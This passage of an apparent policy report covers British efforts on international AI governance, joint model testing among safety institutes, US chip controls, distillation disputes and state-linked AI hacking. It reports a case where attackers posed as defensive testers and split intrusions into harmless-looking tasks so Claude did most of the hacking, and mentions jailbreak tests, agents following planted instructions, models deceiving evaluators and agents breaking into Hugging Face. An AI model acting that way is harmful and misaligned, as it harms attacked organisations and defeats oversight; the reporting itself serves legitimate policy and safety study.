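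The September meeting showed that Washington is willing to use the G20 for AI. Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) reported that the administration wanted other countries to follow its lead, despite tensions between the Commerce Department and the White House technology office. A year earlier, the United States had skipped the G20 summit in Johannesburg and declined to join its declaration, partly because of concerns about the host country, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The G20 normally works by consensus and cannot compel anyone. A British chairman can put AI at the top of the agenda, but if Trump dislikes the declaration he can refuse to join it, leaving Burnham without the support of the country with the most important laboratories.

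Past G20 texts are only mildly encouraging. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) examined 71 official documents from China's presidency in 2016 to Brazil's in 2024 and found no language of competition, race or rivalry in their passages on AI. Turobov reads this as a foundation for cooperation. But the absence may only reflect how diplomats write communiqués, since the United States began controlling chip exports to China during the same period.

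Trump's best-known statements on international AI rules came before Burnham announced the guardrails. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, AP reported, and he had called warnings that AI threatens human survival a "HOAX". His remarks in November about "joint guardrails" with Xi were friendlier, but they concerned a deal between the United States and China alone. A Labour MP told Politico that Beijing and Washington had no idea what Britain wanted from the G20. If the MP is right, neither government has had much of a British plan to react to.

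### The coalition of the willing

According to a Politico report retold by Enikos.gr, a senior figure familiar with the government's discussions said Britain needed something close to a "coalition of the willing", the name for the group of countries that has planned security guarantees for Ukraine. Another said success would be a huge win for middle powers. Politico noted that the Ukraine coalition has worked for nearly two years on arrangements that are not yet in place.

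Some officials imagine two stages. Britain would first seek agreement on technical standards that AI companies could largely oversee themselves. Many of these standards are already under discussion or in development. A formal global agreement on regulation would come later and would probably meet resistance from the United States, China or both. This order makes sense because the first stage requires very little of governments, but it leaves the companies supervising themselves during the period that Burnham considers most urgent.

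The Miami summit is unlikely to settle much. Politico's sources expect the war in Ukraine to dominate it, with no separate session on technology. British officials plan to promote the four guardrails in private meetings there. Jonathan Black, a former sherpa (an official who negotiates for a G20 leader), expects Burnham to give a speech at the summit and serious talks to start only in 2027. The first sherpa meetings, in December or January and again in March, usually set the limits of what leaders can later agree.

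AISI's document on standards, due before Miami, may be modest as well. Andrew Strait, who worked at the institute until August, does not expect fully formed standards, because those take years to develop. One person told Politico that Burnham and his team worked out the guardrails hurriedly over the weekend before his committee appearance. Tim Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer who chairs the parliamentary group on AI, said the guardrails needed much more work.

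The coalition's membership will affect what it can do. In October, Chatham House argued that Britain could strengthen its position by coordinating middle powers. It saw promise in the Call for Control, whose signatories included Singapore and the United Arab Emirates as well as democracies. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had just called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build and govern secure, democratic technology. A group built on shared democratic values would exchange sensitive information more easily, but it would also confirm China's complaint about exclusive groups, and Britain could hardly present it to Beijing as neutral.

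A coalition of middle powers could not regulate the most advanced models by itself either, because the only leading laboratory based in a likely member state is Google DeepMind, which has an American owner. Krasodomski, writing for Chatham House in December, still wanted both the United States and China to take part. The two Chatham House assessments are compatible if the coalition prepares a text that both countries later accept, but they conflict if the coalition becomes a substitute for the two countries' participation.

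A coalition could, however, make access to its markets conditional. Stuart Harvey, a technology executive quoted by IT Pro, suggested that Britain consider making transparency a condition of operating there. A company might respond by releasing its model elsewhere first, but that would be much harder if Germany, Canada and Australia set the same condition at the same time. It is doubtful that they would. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that middle powers fall back on American-led frameworks when they have not built their own, citing Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined.

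A draft that fails in 2027 might still be useful. Wilkinson (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, argues that an AI crisis could lead to lasting international agreement if governments have prepared for it, and recommends ready-made treaty texts with agreed "red lines". This also explains a weakness in Burnham's comparison with 2008. By the time G20 leaders met over the financial crisis, banks had failed and every government wanted to stop the losses. The AI incidents of 2026 have been much smaller and have had only a few victims.

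### Can Britain be an honest broker?

According to Stanciuc, Burnham told reporters before his UN speech that Britain was "uniquely positioned to play a leadership role on AI" because of its technical expertise and its relations with the EU, the United States and China. Singer (2024) had made a fuller version of this argument two years earlier in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*. Britain invited China to Bletchley and acted as a bridge to Washington, and Chinese leaders have repeatedly praised the summit. Neither Britain nor China wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon, or AI models to deceive their developers. Singer advised Britain to limit the talks to such risks and to check that technical exchanges did not strengthen China's AI.

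That argument was stronger in 2024, when the US–China talks had stalled. Bessent and He Lifeng now meet regularly, and their presidents have met three times this year, so the two governments can talk directly and have less use for a go-between. In The Guardian, Robert Booth compared the role Burnham wants to Harold Macmillan's as a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

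Washington and Beijing may have more use for technical help. Their September agreement does not define an incident, and the officials who negotiated it are trade specialists. Britain's AISI could propose a definition and a threshold for reporting, and each government could then adopt both without accepting the other's draft. AISI describes itself in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) argues that the institute gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". Britain has also led the International AI Safety Report, in which more than 100 experts took part, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

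The institute's standing depends on its access to AI models, which either the American companies that make them or Washington can end. Anthropic gave AISI early access to its Mythos models in 2026. In September, however, the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The government did not deny the report, but replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before. In June the Trump administration had blocked Anthropic from exporting two new models on national security grounds, according to a CNBC report carried in NEXTA's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*.

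Britain also has ties to the United States that Beijing will notice. According to *UK's Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US* in The Business Times, Burnham was due to announce a partnership between a British defence AI taskforce and the US Department of War hours before offering himself to the UN as a broker. Its aims include faster delivery of compatible military systems. Britain also shares intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and much of its AI infrastructure will depend on American companies. *'Tech Prosperity Deal' Binds UK to US AI Dominance Strategy* (Kirkwood, 2025) lists £31 billion of planned investment, including £22 billion from Microsoft.

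Suspicion also complicates Britain's relations with China. In September 2025 British prosecutors dropped charges against two men accused of spying on Parliament for China. Both men denied the accusation. Two months later MI5, the domestic security service, warned MPs that Chinese agents were approaching people through LinkedIn. A British official who wanted to send Chinese counterparts the details of a dangerous model would first have to convince the intelligence services. China also has another forum, which does not need a British chairman. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes Xi's promise in July to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through his new AI organisation.

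Britain is an American ally that China is still willing to talk to, so it is not an "honest broker" if that means a neutral party between Washington and Beijing. Both governments could still accept a useful draft from it. Testing methods and a common definition of an incident are better subjects for such a draft than a general statement on human control, which the two rivals can write without Britain.

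## Joint testing and shared scientific assessment

British and American government scientists have tested frontier models together since 2024. Neither country's institute is publicly known to have run a joint test with a Chinese one. Experts from all three countries contribute to the same scientific assessments, but the US government declined to back the 2026 edition of the main one.

### AISI, CAISI and CnAISDA

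The names suggest three counterparts, but only AISI and CAISI test models themselves.

| | AISI (United Kingdom) | CAISI (United States) | CnAISDA (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests frontier models and researches safeguards | Tests models, mainly for national security risks | Represents Chinese institutions abroad |
| Annual budget | About $80 million, going by AP's comparison with CAISI | $10 million | No known published figure |
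| Power to demand a model | None | None | None |
| Access before release | By agreement with the main Western developers | By agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | No known arrangement |

AISI has the most to offer a partner. It employs more than 100 technical staff, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. It also wrote Inspect, free software for testing AI models that several other national institutes now use.

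The Trump administration recently renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the government hired a director in April and fired him within days, that his replacement resigned after a few months, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Its officials now report informally to a White House office. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that the White House could mute findings the industry dislikes, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money.

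Existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, launched CnAISDA as an association around the Paris summit in February 2025. Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment wrote that year that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, while its members continued to do the research. A British scientist who wanted to compare testing methods would therefore need to work with someone at the Shanghai laboratory, and CnAISDA could introduce them.

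### A network without China

In November 2024 nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network's mission statement builds on the statement of intent that leaders signed in Seoul. China had not joined that earlier statement, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. This helps to explain why China was missing at the start, but not why the membership was unchanged a year later, when UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) listed it again.

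By then the group had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, coordinated by Britain. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described the change as part of a wider trend that the British and American institutes had already followed. The new name is a fair description of the network's work. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, members have since met in Seoul and produced a document on best practice in evaluation.

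### The same test in several laboratories

The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, was a trial of the method. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts that were not in a text it had been given. They found that small differences in how each laboratory ran a test could change the score, as could the techniques engineers use to make a large model run more cheaply.

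Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025. Nine members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Farsi and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. The institutes used another AI model to mark the answers and had people check the marks. The two sometimes disagreed, so a laboratory that relied only on the automatic marks could have reached a different result.

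A third exercise, on AI agents, followed in July 2025. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain the part on cybersecurity. The United States belonged to the network throughout, but it is not on the published list of participants for the second or third exercise. The institutes also tested models in Mandarin, without China's participation.

Differences in method would matter a great deal in an international agreement. Suppose three governments agreed to hold back any model that could solve half of a set of hacking tasks. One laboratory might measure 45% and another 55% for the same model because the second allowed more attempts, and neither would have made a mistake. CAISI says its scores on a well-known programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, the software around the model and how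 much text the model may generate. Governments that agreed on a threshold would also need to agree on the test procedure, including these settings.

### Testing between allies

The British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024 under which their AI safety institutes planned at least one joint test and explored exchanging staff. Later that year the institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results. o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges that the American institute used, while the best comparison model solved 35%.

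The cooperation continued after the change of president. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which an attacker could have combined to take control of computers the agent was using. OpenAI had not known about the flaws and fixed them within one business day, which is some of the best evidence that testing changes what companies do. AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

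CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its testing agreements in May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI versions of a model with reduced or no safeguards so that officials can see what it could do if misused. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The most informative tests are the hardest to share with China, because neither the US nor the UK government would willingly show a Chinese laboratory an American model without safeguards.

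In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had reviewed them, and a British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported that a senior US official called this existing policy for every new frontier model. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told the chair of a Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had withheld from AISI earlier that month.

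The administration dropped its request after 17 days, and British access resumed. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. It also noted that Trump's new AI task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents. If that instruction has legal force, it would be the first federal requirement of its kind.

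Burnham offered AISI's expertise to other countries seven weeks later. The Prime Minister's Office did not name the countries or say what they would receive. Anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, can already download Inspect. Unreleased models belong to the companies, so AISI could hardly pass those on. That leaves training, advice on methods and help with running tests, which would be valuable to a government without its own institute.

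The partnerships announced so far are with friendly governments. Britain's October agreement with Canada includes exploring staff exchanges, and a passage printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer routes sensitive reporting through the Five Eyes alliance. On 3 December the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain would work with India on technical standards for human control, according to Asianet Newsable's *UK to Work With India on Developing International AI Safety Standards*. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with both the United States and China, though such contact falls well short of joint model testing.

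### What American and British tests of Chinese models measure

Outsiders can download a Chinese open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, as CAISI has done repeatedly. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in September 2025, found that they trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Agents built on one DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* presented these weaknesses, along with censorship, as possible risks to software developers, consumers and American national security.

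In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. To get a single figure from many benchmarks, it borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference between them:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated the models' abilities by finding the best fit to all the results, using a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that the Chinese model would solve half the time, the American one should succeed more than 90% of the time.

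Results varied a lot around the average. The two models were nearly level in competition mathematics, but GPT-5.5 solved 71% of CAISI's hacking challenges and DeepSeek solved 32%. The gap was similar on CAISI's private programming test. DeepSeek's own published results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its estimate more credible. For the tests that needed an agent, the American officials at CAISI ran the Chinese model using Inspect, which is British software.

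In a narrower study in July 2026, the AI Security Institute found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Later estimates differ, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reported one of up to nine months. These figures cover different skills, models and dates, so they do not contradict each other.

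The two institutes also chose different comparisons. AISI compared open models with closed ones. A hospital or bank can use its result to estimate roughly how soon after a closed model gains a new attack capability anyone will be able to download a model that has it too. CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, which officials can use to see which country is ahead. Both comparisons included DeepSeek V4 Pro, and either measurement could be useful to Chinese scientists. But CAISI (2025) has also published a "CCP alignment score", the share of Chinese Communist Party talking points that a model's answers agree with. That score may matter to users, but Beijing would not agree to a joint test that included it.

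An estimate of how far China trails can become an argument against restraint. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that benchmarks have consistently shown China behind over the past year without easing the fear that it is catching up. If she is right, better measurement alone will not make American officials more willing to accept limits.

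### What Chinese testers publish

Chinese institutions test frontier models too. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published an analysis of risks from American and Chinese models, including hacking, biological and chemical harm, deception and self-copying. The laboratory concluded that none had crossed its "red lines". AISI studies similar risks, which suggests that the two organisations would have plenty to discuss.

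Chinese companies publish much less. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 model releases by nine large Chinese companies and found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Only nine releases had results by launch day. The firm warned that companies may have run tests without publishing the results. It also counted each size and version of a model separately, without applying one version's results to another, which lowers the percentage. Even so, a foreign government that wanted to know how a particular Chinese model had performed would usually have to test it itself.

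A state-led benchmark might help. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building one. Its reported subjects include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), neither of which is closely related to loss of control.

Once a benchmark is published, developers can train their models on it. The American company Scale AI, which built a 600-question chemistry test with CAISI, withholds its questions for this reason, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Rivals could still agree on a method and each write their own secret questions, but they would then need a way to show that the two sets were equally hard.

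### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for a shared review of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it and AISI provides its secretariat. The first full edition came out in January 2025. About 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated experts to its advisory panel. China, Britain and the United States all took part.

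The second edition followed in February 2026, with Britain and China among its backers. Bengio confirmed to *Time* that the United States had declined to support it, although American scientists worked on it. This does not necessarily mean that the US government disputes the report, but it no longer endorses the main shared account of the risks from these models, most of which American companies build.

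The 2026 edition warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The version of China's official safety framework published that September warns that models may deceive evaluators and hide their capabilities, Arab48 reported. Scientists working under a British secretariat and a Chinese standards committee have identified the same weakness in the testing that both countries rely on.

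### The UN scientific panel

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. They serve as individuals, and China and the United States each have two, the most any country may have. Americans therefore contribute to the panel's work even though their government voted against its membership. The members include Wang Jian of China, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota, and Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, a British member.

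The panel must give the UN's Global Dialogue on AI a yearly summary of the evidence. Under its mandate, it must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. It has also issued shorter work, including its September brief on loss of human control.

### From agreed facts to agreed policy

So far, this work has had its clearest effects inside companies and individual governments. OpenAI repaired the flaws that CAISI found, and Burnham based his case for the compact on AISI's letter. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel has led to a rule that all three countries accept.

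One reason is that both bodies describe risks and leave policy to governments. Another is that the evidence remains uncertain where the stakes are highest. Bengio's report calls this an "evidence dilemma" because governments may adopt useless rules if they act early and may act too late if they wait. Two officials can accept every finding and still disagree about which mistake is worse, particularly if one believes a rival would use the delay to catch up.

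Governments seem to have responded faster to incidents than to scientific assessments. Scientists had warned for years about agents evading controls before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel about ten weeks after that attack, though the timing does not prove that the attack caused the agreement. The channel has no definition of an incident, but AISI, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory already measure several of the behaviours that a definition would have to cover.

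## Chip controls, model copying and cyberattacks

Scott Bessent leads the American side of the AI dialogue with China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), his department also directed the writing of the chip rule that the US government announced on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent therefore has a large part both in US talks with China about the dangers of advanced AI and in US efforts to deny China the computing power to build it.

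### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export licence. It restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. In December 2024 the Biden administration extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, as Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explained.

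BIS classifies chips partly by their total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × length in bits of the numbers used

Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. Until January 2026, American officials refused by default to license sales of such chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Under the new rule, sales to China may not delay American orders or exceed half the number of units shipped to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer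 Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

Few Chinese companies seem to have used this opening. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence and that there had been "a paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported. He attributed this to China building its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". He gave no sales figures, and he has an interest in presenting the policy as firm. Chinese policy may also have reduced orders, since Reuters reported in January that Chinese customs officials had told agents not to let the H200 in. In November Trump suggested that sales of Blackwell chips to China might begin in two or three years, by which time newer chips would have overtaken Blackwell, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

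### The November rule and rented chips

The older rules restricted chip sales to Chinese companies but arguably let those companies rent the same chips abroad, as Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains. Many rented chips this way. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top customer of Oracle, Google and other cloud companies. He also described a huge expansion of data centres in Malaysia, much of it for Chinese firms.

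The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that the supplier knows will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under an American arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with the same TPP as the H100, almost three times the threshold. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips for much ordinary business, but it would need a licensed supplier to train even a 2024 model like V3 on rented chips.

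National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out how BIS tried to prevent evasion:

- Operators must add up the computing power of linked data centres, so they cannot split a large order between several sites.
- Renting through an intermediary counts, as does the work of a foreign subsidiary with a Chinese parent.
- The rule covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese customers.
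- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, which gives them until 17 February 2027.

BIS will decide applications case by case, so this is not a complete ban. Companies that notify BIS can also keep renting chips for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to shoppers.

A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with their headquarters in the United States are exempt if their suppliers report the shipments monthly. The exemption does not cover the limit on renting, so an American cloud company could receive chips at a data centre in Malaysia without a country licence but still need a separate licence to serve a large Chinese customer there.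 Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, with an exception for approved companies.

China's commerce ministry said on 17 November that the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents, and it promised countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. In these statements, neither ministry identified a promise that the United States had broken, and the AI passages in the September summit texts do not mention chips.

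American politics explains the rule's timing at least as well as a wish to send Xi a message. The House had passed a bill on remote access in January, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia and the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, had resigned earlier that month. Trump helped get him reinstated a week after the announcement.

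### China's leverage through minerals

China can restrict exports too. It banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States on 3 December 2024, one day after Washington tightened its chip controls, according to Caras y Caretas' *China prorroga hasta el 27 de enero la pausa al veto* (2026). Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and weapons. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). In 2025 Beijing also put controls on rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and the controls helped force Washington to retreat in that year's trade war.

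Both governments suspended some of their restrictions after Trump and Xi agreed a truce in South Korea in October 2025. China paused the mineral ban and its newest rare-earth controls. BIS delayed for a year a rule applying its trade blacklist to the affiliates of listed companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* lists a later extension of the delay.

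China did not carry out its threat of countermeasures in the week after Shenzhen. On 24 November it extended the pause on the mineral ban to 27 January 2027. But Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that exporters still need licences, that sales to the American military remain illegal and that the extension lasts only two months. Beijing can therefore decide on a renewal after the Miami summit and the end of the tariff truce, but before the February deadline for data centres.

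### Accusations of copying

A company without enough chips can avoid some of the work of training a model by learning from a competitor's. In distillation, developers send many questions to a strong model, collect its answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. The original method also used the probabilities the stronger model gave each possible answer, but customers of a commercial service usually see only text. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling another company's model against its terms of service.

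In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI made similar accusations against DeepSeek. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused entities based mainly in China of copying American models on an industrial scale.

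The Chinese government calls such accusations groundless. DeepSeek gave a more specific answer in 2025, when *Nature* published its research on the R1 model. The company said it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That answer concerns an earlier model and does not address Anthropic's claims about fraudulent accounts.

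Outsiders cannot check much of this because only Anthropic has its customer records. The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copying helped. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges, so copying Claude is a poor explanation for its success. MiniMax has signed the Seoul safety commitments. The accusations against it, if true, would cast doubt on those commitments, because Anthropic warns that a distilled model may acquire dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards.

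### Restricting access to American models

American companies have responded by closing their services to Chinese customers. Anthropic already withheld Claude from China, and in September 2025 it also barred companies majority-owned by Chinese entities, wherever they are based.

The Trump administration went further in June 2026 by blocking the export of two new Anthropic models, which cut off foreign nationals' access to them. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person works in California. Chinese customers already had little access, so the suspension mainly affected people in friendly countries. Together with the White House's 17-day attempt in September to delay British testing, it showed American allies that their access depends on decisions in Washington.

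The administration has kept this power but has not written a general rule for it. Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of some models' weights, but Trump's officials never enforced it and the November rule formally repealed it. Companies and allied governments therefore have no published threshold for determining which future models the United States will hold back.

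### State-linked hacking with AI

The best-known case of a state allegedly using AI to run cyberattacks involved an American model. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. Anthropic said it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

The operators chose the targets and told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. They divided each attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at four to six decision points in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude sometimes made up passwords or presented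 public information as secret, which slowed the attackers.

Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic did not name the victims or publish technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other companies look for the same attackers. It did not explain in detail why it blamed the Chinese state. It also had to correct a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second; the attackers made thousands in total, often several per second. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its models are powerful and that it can catch people who misuse them. These objections weaken the claims about autonomy and attribution more than the claim that somebody used Claude for hacking.

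China says it opposes hacking and makes accusations of its own. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time, though it did not describe this as an AI attack.

In November 2026, Bessent said that people were using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks and that a technological lead for American laboratories was the best defence. The AsiaOne report of his remarks includes no example of such an attack. His claim about cyberattacks is plausible, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, but it does not imply that Beijing ordered any. Anthropic could close GTG-1002's accounts once it noticed them, but a criminal running a Chinese model on his own computer has no account to close. An American lead would help only if defenders could use the better models before attackers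 got similar ones.

### Britain's restrictions

Britain restricts Chinese technology mainly through rules on investment and equipment. In 2020 the government ordered telecoms companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, lets ministers block or undo deals in sensitive fields, including AI and computer chips. The first deal they blocked under it would have licensed computer vision technology from the University of Manchester to a Beijing company. Later in 2022 they made Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner, sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip factory, in Newport.

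The act applies to buyers from every country, so it is less openly directed at China than the American chip rules are. Britain also has no equivalent of Nvidia whose products it could withhold. Britain and China still held talks in May 2025 and May 2026 with all these measures in place, but Wang Yi's request that Britain keep its security concerns "within reasonable bounds" suggests that China still resents the measures.

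### Do controls destroy trust?

One argument against chip controls is that China will not make a safety agreement with a country that is trying to hold back its AI industry. Beijing may suspect that a proposed safety limit is another way to keep it behind, and Chinese companies may hide weaknesses that the United States could exploit. If controls regularly stopped cooperation, talks should have broken down soon after each new round of controls.

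| Period | Controls | Talks and agreements on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October–November 2023 | US tightens chip controls on 17 October | China joins the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November; Biden and Xi then agree to hold talks |
| November–December 2024 | US adds chip controls on 2 December; China bans mineral exports to the US the next day | Biden and Xi had agreed on human control of nuclear weapons on 16 November |
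| April–October 2025 | China restricts rare earths twice; US extends its blacklist to affiliates | No known official talks |
| November 2025–May 2026 | Both sides suspend some measures; US eases its policy on the H200 in January | Trump and Xi agree to open a dialogue in May |
| June–September 2026 | China protests over US moves to close chip "loopholes" | First round of the new dialogue; agreement on an incident channel |
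| November 2026 | US restricts rented chips on 16 November | Trump and Xi meet on 19 November; no announced round of the dialogue |

Chip controls have not always stopped China from agreeing to cooperate on AI. China signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after a major tightening of the controls, and agreed to the incident channel about three months after protesting over the "loopholes". Xi still welcomed Trump at the airport in November 2026. The Chinese account of their meeting promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

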